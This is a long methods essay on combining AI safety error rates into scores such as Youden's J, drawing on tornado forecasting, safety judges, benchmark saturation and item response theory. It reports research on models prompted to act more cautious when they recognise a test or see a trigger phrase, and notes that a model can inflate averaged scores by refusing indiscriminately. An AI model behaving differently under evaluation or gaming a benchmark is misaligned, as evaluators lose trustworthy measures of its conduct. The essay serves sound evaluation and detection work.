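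The traits for direct requests and longer scenarios had a correlation of 0.785, so a model that was good at refusing one was usually good at refusing the other. The copyright trait was less closely related to them, with correlations of 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, and less on any judgement that the request is harmful. With the copyright replies removed, two traits still predicted the rest slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293), so copyright does not explain all of the difference between traits.

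Mixing the traits also distorts comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability and looked for prompts on which the two groups still differed. They found 13, but only one remained after they matched the models separately for each type of prompt. The drop is consistent with the single score combining different abilities, but it doesn't rule out real differences between the companies on particular subjects. The sample was small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from the same company are often closely related.

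About a quarter of the HarmBench prompts concern copyright. Suppose two models refuse every other harmful request and get the same scores on the other four tests, but one reproduces all the protected texts and the other reproduces none. Their HarmBench scores would differ by 0.25 and their HELM Safety averages by 0.05. *XSTest* is the only test that covers over-refusal, and its scores in the institute's table range from 0.95 to 0.99, a spread that changes the average by only 0.008. In a comparison of leading models, reproducing memorised song lyrics or book passages could therefore change the overall safety score several times as much as the largest difference on *XSTest*.

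## Easy negatives: weather forecasts, safety judges and rare violations

The strictest models in *RefusalBench* refused nearly all the dual-use prompts, so differences in their J scores came from over-refusals. The reverse happens when a test contains a great many harmless cases that almost any system passes. Every system's false-alarm rate is close to zero, so J nearly equals sensitivity. Weather forecasters, who call sensitivity the **hit rate**, encountered this problem in the 1880s. The problem matters for AI because most replies an automated safety judge has to grade are harmless.

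### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results in a single table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
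| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, and in some districts every time for three months, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert objected that Finley had treated forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were very rare.

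The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score that November. He subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate:

28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

This is J, which Peirce derived 66 years before Youden. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the forecasts and someone guessing at random made the rest. Together they would produce Finley's two rates if the infallible forecaster made 52.3% of the forecasts and the guesser announced a tornado about 5.5% of the time. Someone who never forecasts a tornado scores 0, which addresses Gilbert's complaint.

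But Finley's false alarms, which made up 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts, lowered his score by only 0.026, from 0.549 to 0.523. He does much worse on other scores from the period. He gets 0.216 on Gilbert's own, which corrects for lucky guesses, and 0.142 on one by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle. Unlike J, both depend on how many of the tornado forecasts came true.

Each missed tornado lowers J by 1/51 and each false alarm by 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much. A forecaster therefore gets the highest expected J by forecasting a tornado whenever its probability exceeds 51/2,803, or 1.8%. If Finley had issued 500 more tornado forecasts and 15 of them had come true, he would have caught 43 of the 51 tornadoes, with 557 false alarms. J would have risen to 0.641, even though the share of his tornado forecasts that were right would have fallen from 28% to 7%.

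With so few false alarms relative to the quiet cases, J nearly equals the hit rate. As events become rarer, the Heidke score, which Doolittle wrote down in 1888, approaches 2TS/(1 + TS), where TS is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Stephenson, in a brief history of forecasting scores, credits this result to Doswell and colleagues in 1990. The limit equals F1, so it ignores correct forecasts of no tornado but, unlike J, still penalises false alarms. Finley's Heidke score is 0.355, close to the limit of 0.371.

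### Rare events and easy non-events

Rarity can affect J even though J does not depend on the ratio of events to non-events. Ferro and Stephenson explain in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that this independence holds only as long as the sampled events still represent all events and the sampled non-events still represent all non-events. A sample of winter days alone would give a different impression of a rain forecaster's skill than a sample of all seasons.

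Ten more springs like that of 1884 would have brought Finley more quiet days and more false alarms in proportion, and J would have stayed about the same. Adding days on which nobody would expect a tornado is different. Suppose that all 72 false alarms fell among the 300 most threatening cases without a tornado. Finley's J would then depend on which non-events someone chose to count:

| Cases without a tornado | False-alarm rate | J |
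|---|---|---|
| The 300 most threatening | 0.240 | 0.309 |
| All 2,752 | 0.026 | 0.523 |
| 27,520, after adding quiet winter days | 0.003 | 0.546 |

Finley's forecasts are the same in every row. This is another example of the spectrum effect, this time among the harmless cases. H. A. Hazen recognized this problem in 1887, when he distinguished the chance of a tornado on any day of the year from the chance on the 50 or so days when one was very likely.

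When an event is rare, its absence is usually easy to predict, though in principle it can be hard. The conditions that could produce a tornado are uncommon, so on most days it is easy to predict that there won't be one. The same is probably true of conversations with a chatbot. Few contain a serious violation, and most of the others are about recipes, homework or code and don't resemble one.

Ecologists use J under the name "true skill statistic" to judge maps that predict where a species lives. According to *Without quality presence–absence data, discrimination metrics such as TSS can be misleading*, researchers spared the statistic much of the criticism they made of rival scores because they regarded it as independent of prevalence. It requires places where the species is known to be absent, but researchers often have only background points, which are locations sampled from the map without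 confirming that the species is absent. *Two alternative evaluation metrics to replace the true skill statistic* (Wunderlich, Lin and colleagues, 2019) proposes other scores for these maps.

The size of the background can determine which model scores higher. In an invented example, two models of where a mountain plant grows are tested on 5,000 background points in the mountains. Model X finds 60% of the known sites and also predicts the plant at 1,000 of the background points, for a J of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Model Y finds 70% of the sites and predicts the plant at 2,000 background points, for a J of 0.30. The researcher then adds 45,000 points from the surrounding lowlands, where neither model predicts the plant. The false-alarm rates fall to 0.02 and 0.04, and J rises to 0.58 for X and 0.66 for Y, so the model with the higher hit rate now scores higher.

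### A defence of the heavier penalty for misses

Some researchers see the extra weight on misses as a merit. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that J is the only adequate published skill score for forecasts of tornadoes, landslides and avalanches. They want a score to correct for lucky guesses, to judge forecasts against what happened rather than the reverse, and to penalise a missed disaster more than a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each make six mistakes. One misses a single event and raises five false alarms, for a J of 0.823. The other misses five events and raises one, for a J of 0.498. Most people would prefer the first forecaster, but many other scores rate the two as equal.

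Ebert and Milne compare J with the Heidke score on a method of avalanche forecasting that looks up past days with similar snow and weather, and predicts an avalanche if enough of those days had one. J is highest when the method requires two such days with Swiss data and three with Scottish data. The Heidke score is highest at three and five respectively, which produces fewer warnings. At every setting, at least 70% of the Swiss avalanche predictions were wrong. Ebert and Milne accept that J encourages more false alarms than the Heidke score, but leave open how many are too many.

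The difficulty with this defence is that the weight depends only on how rare tornadoes are in the data. A miss counts 54 times as much as a false alarm in Finley's table because the table has 54 times as many cases without a tornado as with one. Adding the quiet winter days would raise the weight to 540, though tornadoes would be no deadlier and false alarms no less disruptive. A forecaster may well want to penalise misses heavily, but the right penalty depends on how much harm each error does, and the number of uneventful days is a poor guide to that.

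Ferro and Stephenson had a different problem in mind when they designed a new score for rare events. As forecasters define an event more strictly, for example by counting only heavier and heavier rain, hit rates and false-alarm rates both tend to fall towards zero, and J falls with them. Their symmetric extremal dependence index is

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]/[ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)],

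where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Because of the logarithms, SEDI still responds to F when F is very small. It gives Finley 0.75. But with the quiet winter days it would give him 0.84, so padding the harmless cases inflates SEDI more than J. And as F approaches zero SEDI approaches 1, however many events the forecaster misses. SEDI therefore breaks down near an error rate of zero, like the other log-scale scores.

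### J as the slope of a safety judge

The strongest case for J in AI evaluation concerns the choice of a judge, a program that marks each of a model's replies as a violation or not. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that a developer usually wants to know which of two models breaks the rules more often, and so needs a judge that preserves the difference between their violation rates.

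Let x be the true share of a model's replies that are violations. The judge flags some of the violations correctly and some of the harmless replies by mistake, so the share it flags is

y = sensitivity · x + FPR · (1 − x) = FPR + J · x,

where FPR is the judge's false-alarm rate. For two models with true shares x₁ and x₂, the FPR cancels, which leaves

y₂ − y₁ = J · (x₂ − x₁).

J is the slope of the line relating the measured violation rate to the true one. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, J is 0.61. For two models with true violation rates of 10% and 20%, the measured rates are then 21.1% and 27.2%. Both are too high, but the gap between them is 6.1 points, which is 0.61 times the true gap of 10 points. A judge with a J of 0.3 would shrink the same gap to 3 points.

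This gives J a meaning that F1 and accuracy lack. Collot and colleagues also prefer a single number because one judge may have higher sensitivity and another higher specificity, leaving it unclear which judge to choose. They recommend reporting balanced accuracy because its scale is more familiar.

They illustrate the choice with two pairs of judges from their own work, each tested on 1,000 replies with known labels. The first pair looked for safety violations, which made up 8.3% of the replies. The second pair checked whether replies followed a required format, and 20% of those replies were in the class the judges had to find. The F1 scores here follow from the published counts, and the letters are new:

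| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (first pair) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| B (first pair) | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| C (second pair) | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.225 |
| D (second pair) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

B scores higher than A on accuracy and F1 but lower on J. In the second pair, D scores higher than C on accuracy but lower on J. Collot and colleagues treat the ranking by J as correct in both cases.

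They then ran a simulation with 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario had five models, with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges. They found which judge put the models closest to their true order, and checked how often each score would have picked that judge from a separate set of labelled replies:

| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
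|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Average of F1 for both classes | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also did best when they varied the number of labelled replies and the number of replies per model. (The main text gives 200 replies per model and 800 labelled ones, the appendix 2,000 of each.)

The simulated judges, however, were unlike those a developer would normally consider. Their sensitivity and false-alarm rate were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of such judges have a negative J, so they flag a larger share of harmless replies than of violations and tend to rank models in the wrong order. Avoiding them is useful, but a developer would discard them anyway. All three judges would have a false-alarm rate below 5% in only one scenario in 8,000, or about 12 of the 100,000. All five models would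 have violation rates below 5% in less than one expected scenario in the whole simulation.

Collot and colleagues tested rare violations in the labelled replies used to choose a judge, reducing their share to as little as 0.5%, and balanced accuracy still performed best. But they did not make violations rare in the models that the judge then had to compare.

### Comparing models that rarely break the rules

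The slope argument is about the size of the measured difference. Detecting that difference also depends on the noise around it, and false alarms add noise.

Suppose judges C and D compare two models, with true violation rates of 1% and 2%, on 1,000 replies from each. The first model's replies include 10 violations. Judge C flags two or three of them and about 25 harmless replies, so around nine in ten of its flags are wrong. For the second model, it flags about five violations and again about 25 harmless replies. Its expected totals are 27.25 and 29.5, a difference that chance could easily hide. Judge D has a lower J and finds fewer violations, but all its flags are correct, and its count doubles with the true rate, from two to four.

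A standard formula gives the number of replies needed from each model for an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level:

n = 7.85 · [y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂)]/(y₂ − y₁)².

Judge C needs about 85,000 replies per model and judge D about 12,000. The judge with the higher J needs seven times as many. The disadvantage shrinks as violations become more common:

| True violation rates | Replies needed with judge C (J = 0.225) | Replies needed with judge D (J = 0.20) |
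|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 7,700,000 | 118,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 85,000 | 12,000 |
| 10% and 20% | 1,710 | 1,140 |
| 50% and 60% | 3,920 | 3,840 |
| 70% and 80% | 4,840 | 5,000 |

For small differences, C does better than D only when the true rate is above about 62%. Collot and colleagues concluded that C was better from a labelled set where the rate was 20%, but even at that rate C would need about a third more replies than D.

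D's perfect specificity is based on 800 harmless replies, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.37% (the upper 95% limit). At that rate, D would need about 27,000 replies to compare 1% with 2%, still less than a third of what C needs.

J is misleading here because it gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of sensitivity. C has 5 points more sensitivity than D and 2.5 points less specificity, so its J is higher. But when 99% of the replies are harmless, the lost specificity adds far more false flags than the extra sensitivity adds correct ones. An arm close to its maximum can therefore contribute little to J and still matter more than the other arm to anyone using the judge.

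Doolittle's score from 1885 describes the need for replies better than J does. It is the square of the Matthews correlation between the true labels and the judge's labels, which in this notation is

r² = J² · x(1 − x)/[y(1 − y)].

For small differences, an imperfect judge needs 1/r² times as many replies as a perfect one. At a true violation rate of 1.5%, midway between the two models, r² is 0.027 for C and 0.198 for D, so C needs about 37 times as many replies and D about five times as many. The Matthews correlation depends on the mix of cases, which is an advantage here if the evaluator calculates it for the violation rate expected in use rather than the rate in the labelled set.

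D also has higher accuracy than C when violations are rare. But at a violation rate of 1%, a judge that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.99, compared with 0.968 for C. Gilbert's objection to Finley's percentages also applies here, so evaluators can't solve the problem by going back to accuracy.

### When false alarms differ between models

The slope argument also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. When violations are rare, even a tiny difference in those rates can reverse a comparison. Suppose C wrongly flags 2.8% of the harmless replies from a model with a violation rate of 1%, and 2.5% of those from a model with a rate of 2%. C will then flag 3.02% of all the first model's replies and 2.95% of the second's, so the model with half as many violations will look slightly worse, and judging more replies would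 only make this wrong result look more certain.

False-alarm rates can vary far more than that with the kind of reply. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a detector that flagged none of one model's 48 ordinary replies but all 48 of its replies that quoted a text with permission. A judge that made the same errors would penalise whichever model quotes more.

C is even less suitable for estimating how often a single model breaks the rules. When two models are compared, C's false-alarm rate cancels out, but to recover x from one measured rate, an evaluator has to subtract it. With 800 harmless examples, the evaluator can estimate the false-alarm rate only to within about 1.1 percentage points either way. If the true violation rate is 1%, violations raise C's measured rate only 0.225 points above its false-alarm rate, so the uncertainty is nearly five times as large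 as the increase the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Where J remains the better guide

F1 and accuracy are still poor guides for choosing a judge when violations are common. For two models with violation rates of 20% and 30%, judge A from the first pair needs about 870 replies per model and judge B about 1,030. J ranks A higher, while accuracy and F1 favor B, which needs about a fifth more replies. At rates of 1% and 2%, B needs slightly fewer replies than A, about 49,000 compared with about 54,000. Choosing by J is a serious mistake in the second pair because D has almost no false alarms, whereas both judges in the first pair have many.

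Collot and colleagues advise looking at both error rates alongside balanced accuracy, and warn that a judge with a higher score may raise more false alarms. They add that methods for correcting a judge's errors save many labels only when its verdicts correlate strongly with the truth, a condition close to Doolittle's criterion.

Sensitivity and specificity also remain useful because they do not depend on the class ratio. An evaluator can measure them on a labelled set in which a fifth of the replies are violations, then calculate how the judge will perform where only one reply in a hundred is a violation. F1 or accuracy alone would not allow this. The calculation does require harmless examples that resemble the harmless replies the judge will process in use. If the harmless examples are mostly recipes and homework, a judge that wrongly flags every medical question may appear to have no false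 alarms.

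## How to test whether a two-sided score still measures both errors

Several checks can show whether a combined score has come to measure only one kind of error. Most need only each system's two error rates, so a reader can run them on someone else's leaderboard. They are ordered here from least to most demanding. Each can mislead differently, so an evaluator should try more than one.

### Both rates with their intervals

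The simplest check is to print sensitivity and specificity next to the combined score, each with a confidence interval, and compare how much each rate varies across models. In a test by Deniz and colleagues, models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family handled 98–99% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 78–84% of the harmless ones. Differences between these models on the harmful prompts can therefore change the combined score, J, by little more than 0.01, while differences on the harmless prompts can change it by about 0.06. If nearly all the models' intervals overlap for one rate but not for the other, the differences in the score probably come from the second rate.

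Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference when all the systems answer the same prompts. Suppose one system misses 10 of 200 harmful prompts, and another misses the same 10 and 8 more. Their miss rates are 5% (95% interval 2.7% to 9.0%) and 9% (5.8% to 13.8%), so the intervals overlap. But their results differ on only eight prompts, and the first system does better on all eight, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. An evaluator should compare the systems prompt by prompt before concluding that an arm is uninformative.

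### Systems and prompts at the extreme

Researchers who design health questionnaires use a rule of thumb that a questionnaire has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score, because its scores can't distinguish between those people or show any improvement in them. *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007) includes this rule among its standards. It drew on existing guidelines and on agreement within one research group, so the 15% threshold is a convention rather than the result of a calculation.

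In *RefusalBench*, four of the 19 models refused every dual-use prompt and four others refused no harmless prompts. That puts 21% of the models at the limit on each arm, so both arms have a ceiling effect by this rule. Anthropic's standard harmful prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 have no ceiling effect by the same rule, because none of the four models scored exactly 100%, yet Anthropic called the tests saturated. The rule can miss saturation when a test has thousands of prompts, because even an excellent model will fail one or two. It is also too sensitive for a small group of systems, since one perfect system out of six already puts 17% at the limit.

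Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a measure that allows for the size of the test. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are close to the highest score anyone has reached and their scores are too similar to tell apart. To measure this, they take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and calculate

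saturation index = exp(−R²).

The saturation index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 scored at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

The index was designed for whole benchmarks, but it works just as well on one arm at a time. Take the five invented systems with sensitivities from 0.99 to 1.00 and specificities from 0.60 to 0.95. With 100 prompts per arm, the index is 0.90 for sensitivity, which means the harmful arm is saturated, and 0.01 for specificity, which means the harmless arm is not.

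The index's exact values depend on a debatable choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who use the square root of the number of prompts so that very large benchmarks don't dominate their results. With this rule, 100 prompts count as 10. If all 100 counted, the index for sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.36, which is only "moderate" on their scale. When they used the full number of prompts for their 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label. The index is therefore better for comparing two arms than for declaring one saturated.

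Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for models that are too similar to tell apart but still well below the ceiling. The distinction matters for judging whether a task is solved, but not for a combined score, because in both cases the arm cancels out when models are compared on J. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against looking for a universal score that marks saturation, because saturation depends on the models and on how the test is run.

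It also helps to count the prompts on which the systems get different results, because a prompt can't affect their ranking if they all get the same result on it. In *RefusalBench*, the four Claude models all get the same result on each of the 47 dual-use prompts.

### Effective weights

An evaluator who has both rates for each system can calculate each rate's effective weight, which is its share of the variation in the combined score. A weight near 1 for one rate and near 0 for the other indicates that the score now measures only one kind of error. A negative weight indicates the same thing if that rate hardly varies.

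Sampling noise can hide the fact that a score measures only one kind of error. Suppose every system has a true sensitivity of 0.90 and is tested on 50 harmful prompts. The measured sensitivities will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.042. If the specificities vary by about as much, and the evaluator has measured them precisely on thousands of prompts, sensitivity will have an effective weight of about one half. The score will seem to measure both errors, although every system has the same true rate of missing harmful requests.

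The remedy is to compare the variance of each rate with the variance that luck alone would produce, which is roughly

p(1 − p)/n

for an average rate p and n independent prompts. If the two are about equal, the arm has shown no real differences between systems, whatever its effective weight.

### Rankings with one arm held constant

Many readers care only about how the systems rank. To see whether sensitivity or specificity determines the ranking, an evaluator can give every system the same sensitivity, recalculate the score and compare the new ranking with the old one, then do the same with specificity. For J, each new ranking is the ranking by the other rate alone.

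Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of systems, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and reversed ones a τ of −1. The following values for the dual-use J come from the rates that Weidener and colleagues published, with the usual adjustment for ties:

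| Models in *RefusalBench* | τ with sensitivity held constant | τ with specificity held constant |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | −0.43 | 0.77 |
| Seven strict models | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| Twelve permissive models | −0.51 | 0.94 |

Across all 19 models, this check would suggest that the ranking mostly reflects misses. Among the seven strict models, though, removing the sensitivities does not change the order. Like the effective weights, the check therefore needs to be repeated within the group someone is choosing from, or across one model's successive versions when judging whether the latest is better.

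The warning sign of collapse is a high τ on one side and a much lower τ on the other. A high τ alone doesn't establish collapse. If the systems that refuse the most harmful requests also answer the most harmless ones, either rate will reproduce the ranking by J, and both values of τ will be high. τ also doesn't measure how far apart the systems are. Three of the strict models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, differ by only about one refusal each out of roughly 235 replies to harmless prompts, so another run could easily reorder them.

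### Deliberately worsened systems

The checks so far use existing results, so they can't show whether the test would detect a kind of failure that none of the systems has. To find out, an evaluator needs to check that the score falls for at least two systems that are worse in a known way, one that misses more harmful requests than before and one that refuses more harmless ones.

Evaluators often include a system that refuses everything and one that answers everything, which helps catch a badly built score. HELM Safety would fail this check, since a model that refused every open-ended request would still score about 0.88. But the formula for J gives both systems a 0 on any test, so the check can't distinguish a set of harmful prompts so blunt that every real model refuses them from a much better set.

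A more realistic failure affects only some requests. Suppose a new version of a model has started to help with any harmful request that involves writing code, and that 2% of the harmful prompts in a test are of this kind. Sensitivity then falls by at most 0.02, or four prompts out of 200. An evaluator who sees only the combined score would probably put that down to chance. In general, if a share q of an arm's prompts are of the affected kind, and the error rate on them rises by d, J falls by

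q · d.

An evaluator can use this formula to calculate how large a drop the test should show before building it. If the expected drop is smaller than the width of the confidence interval, the test needs more prompts of that kind.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), two of them from the UK AI Security Institute, built several such altered systems for a different purpose, which was to detect models that behave differently when they recognise a test. They gave models 196 direct requests from HarmBench and used a system prompt to tell them that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some versions the instruction applied to every request, and in others only to the model's weakest subject or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

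The researchers measured the effect on a scale where models typically differ by about 1. The blanket instruction raised a model's estimated tendency to refuse by a median of 1.69, and the narrower ones by only 0.24 to 0.35. The narrow changes were much easier to see in the pattern of replies. A statistic that detects models failing easy prompts while passing hard ones flagged 90% of the versions with the subject-specific instruction and 97% of those with the trigger phrase, at a setting that also flags 10% of ordinary models. It flagged only 35% of the versions with the blanket instruction, because their replies looked like those of ordinary strict models.

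HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the extra caution improved the models' scores. On a two-sided test, the same caution should worsen their scores, provided the harmless prompts include some that an over-cautious model would refuse.

This check requires the evaluator to guess how future models will fail, which is an obvious weakness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models prompted to misbehave may be easier to catch than models trained to misbehave. A score that doesn't move when it should has certainly failed, but a score that does move has passed only for the failures someone thought to build.

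### How much each prompt can tell

The last check works on individual prompts and requires the results of many systems on each one. It uses item response theory, which Stewart and colleagues applied to HarmBench. If θ is the strength of a system's trait, P its chance of passing a prompt, and a how sharply the prompt separates strong systems from weak ones, then the **information** that the prompt provides about θ is

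I = a²P(1 − P).

Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the estimated θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

P(1 − P) is 0.25 when a system has an even chance of passing and 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, when it passes 99% of the time. If a is 1 throughout, 100 prompts that a system passes 99% of the time provide about as much information as four that it passes half the time. The standard error of the system's estimated strength is then about 1, as large as the usual differences between models. If a harmful arm provides little total information at the strength of the systems being compared, it can't rank them, however many prompts it contains.

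How informative a prompt is depends on the square of *a* as well as on the pass rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that *a* varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark they studied, so its square varied by a factor of about 100. An easy prompt with an *a* of 5 is about as informative at a 99% pass rate as a prompt with an *a* of 1 at 50%. But estimates of *a* are unreliable when there are few systems. On HarmBench, the 25 prompts that seemed sharpest for one half of the models kept only 38% of their apparent sharpness in the other half. They kept 76% after the researchers added a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical ones.

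The study covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. It excludes 188 prompts that had no usable answers or on which every model got the same result. That is a small share, but the pool included models with only a billion parameters, which fail many prompts that larger models pass. Leading models alone would probably all get the same result on far more prompts.

The study also shows why an evaluator should analyse the two arms separately. Models that did well on the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on *OR-Bench*'s hardest harmless prompts, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. A single trait fitted to all three benchmarks would mostly measure strictness, the general readiness to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models by their average score on the three benchmarks, then estimated that ranking from 25 well-chosen prompts.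 The estimate had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. When they reversed the *OR-Bench* score, so that refusing harmless requests counted in a model's favour, the correlation rose to 0.96.

The reversed average is easier to measure because all its parts rise as a model refuses more, but a model that refuses everything would rank first. J is designed to subtract one tendency to refuse from the other, which makes it harder to estimate from a few prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any average. They warn that a model can raise its score on an unweighted average by refusing indiscriminately.

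Item response theory can also make a saturated arm seem to distinguish between models again. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 prompts from AnthropicRedTeam. But the estimates of θ for these models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were nearly five units apart.

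Those two models do differ, since one failed about 43 prompts and the other about one. But most of the added distance arises because the scale stretches differences near the top, as the diagnostic odds ratio does. Estimates near the top are also much less certain. If a were 1 for every prompt, the standard error of θ would be about 0.16 for the model with 43 failures and about 1.0 for the model with one. A gap of one unit between two of the best models could come from a single reply.

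### What a perfect result proves

A system that refuses every harmful prompt in a test has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate may be higher. If the true rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the 95% upper limit:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system misses none of 75 harmful requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.9%, at 95% confidence. Any higher rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Surgeons use a simpler formula for complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend estimating the limit as 3/n when n, the number of cases, is above 30, which gives 4.0% here. To show with the same confidence that a system misses fewer than one harmful request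 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The formula assumes independent cases, and repeated prompts usually aren't independent. Seven models in *RefusalBench* refused all 15 plainly harmful prompts in all five trials. Weidener and colleagues count these as 75 cases and report an interval for the refusal rate of 95.1% to 100%. (Its lower end is a little below 96.1% because it comes from a two-sided method.) If the five replies to each prompt are practically copies, there are only 15 cases. The researchers also generated the prompts from eight templates, so if a model responds to the template more than to the protein named in it, there may be only eight. The same applies to the dual-use prompts that the Claude models refused:

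| Perfect result | What counts as one case | Cases | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful prompts | Each reply | 75 | 3.9% |
| Plainly harmful prompts | Each prompt | 15 | 18% |
| Plainly harmful prompts | Each template | 8 | 31% |
| Dual-use prompts | Each reply | 235 | 1.3% |
| Dual-use prompts | Each prompt | 47 | 6.2% |

Which row is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For how reliably a model refuses these particular 15 prompts, all 75 replies count. For how it treats other requests of the same kind, the number of different prompts matters more. A standard correction for k replies to each of N prompts is

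effective number of cases = Nk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With ρ = 0.5, the 75 replies are worth 25 cases, for a limit of 11%. With ρ = 0.9, they are worth about 16, for a limit of 17%.

A perfect result can't be used to estimate ρ, because nothing in it varies. But other results in *RefusalBench* suggest that ρ is high. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave the same outcome in 697 of 703 matched trials on the main prompts. If two versions of a model agree that often, five replies from one version probably provide little more information than one reply would. Every Claude refusal of the plainly harmful prompts also came from a content filter, which may well treat the same text the same way each time. The limit is therefore probably much closer to 18% than to 3.9%.

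A low limit would still apply only to requests like those in the test. Someone who wants dangerous help can rephrase a request until it works, which is very different from drawing one request at random.

### Intervals that vanish at 100%

Many evaluators would not see any of this uncertainty, because the most common methods put it at zero. The textbook standard error of a rate p is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

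When p is 1, the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, whether the test had 15 prompts or 15,000. The bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed replies and measures how much the result varies, also gives an interval with no width, because if every observed reply is a refusal, every new sample has a refusal rate of 100%. Adjusting the standard error for related prompts doesn't help, since the adjustment also depends on differences between replies.

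Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 prompts, 95% intervals from the textbook formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also did poorly. They recommend the Wilson interval, which Weidener and colleagues used for their refusal rates, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 75 refusals out of 75, this Bayesian method and the exact formula both give an upper limit on the miss rate that rounds to 3.9%. When prompts came in related groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size in their simulations.

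The error also affects the combined score, J. The textbook formula for J's interval adds no uncertainty for an arm with a perfect score, so the interval is too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 has a J of 0.671, but if its miss rate on dual-use prompts were at the limit of 6.2%, J would be about 0.61, before allowing for any uncertainty in its over-refusal rate.

This uncertainty matters most for detectors of rare events, because a tiny rise in the false positive rate barely changes J but can make most of their alarms false. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives one false positive in 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it, yet J changes by less than 0.0001. An AI company that scans millions of conversations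 for a rare kind of misuse would face the same problem, and would need tens of thousands of harmless examples to tell which of these two tests its detector resembled.

### Mislabelled prompts and false ceilings

Label errors can put the real ceiling below 100%. If 2% of the prompts in the harmful arm are actually harmless, a model that makes no mistakes answers them and gets a sensitivity of 0.98, while a model that refuses them as well gets 1.00. The better model then ranks lower, and it could raise its score to 1.00 only by refusing harmless prompts. Counting the systems at 100% won't reveal this ceiling, although the index of Akhtar and colleagues might, because it uses the best score any model has reached.

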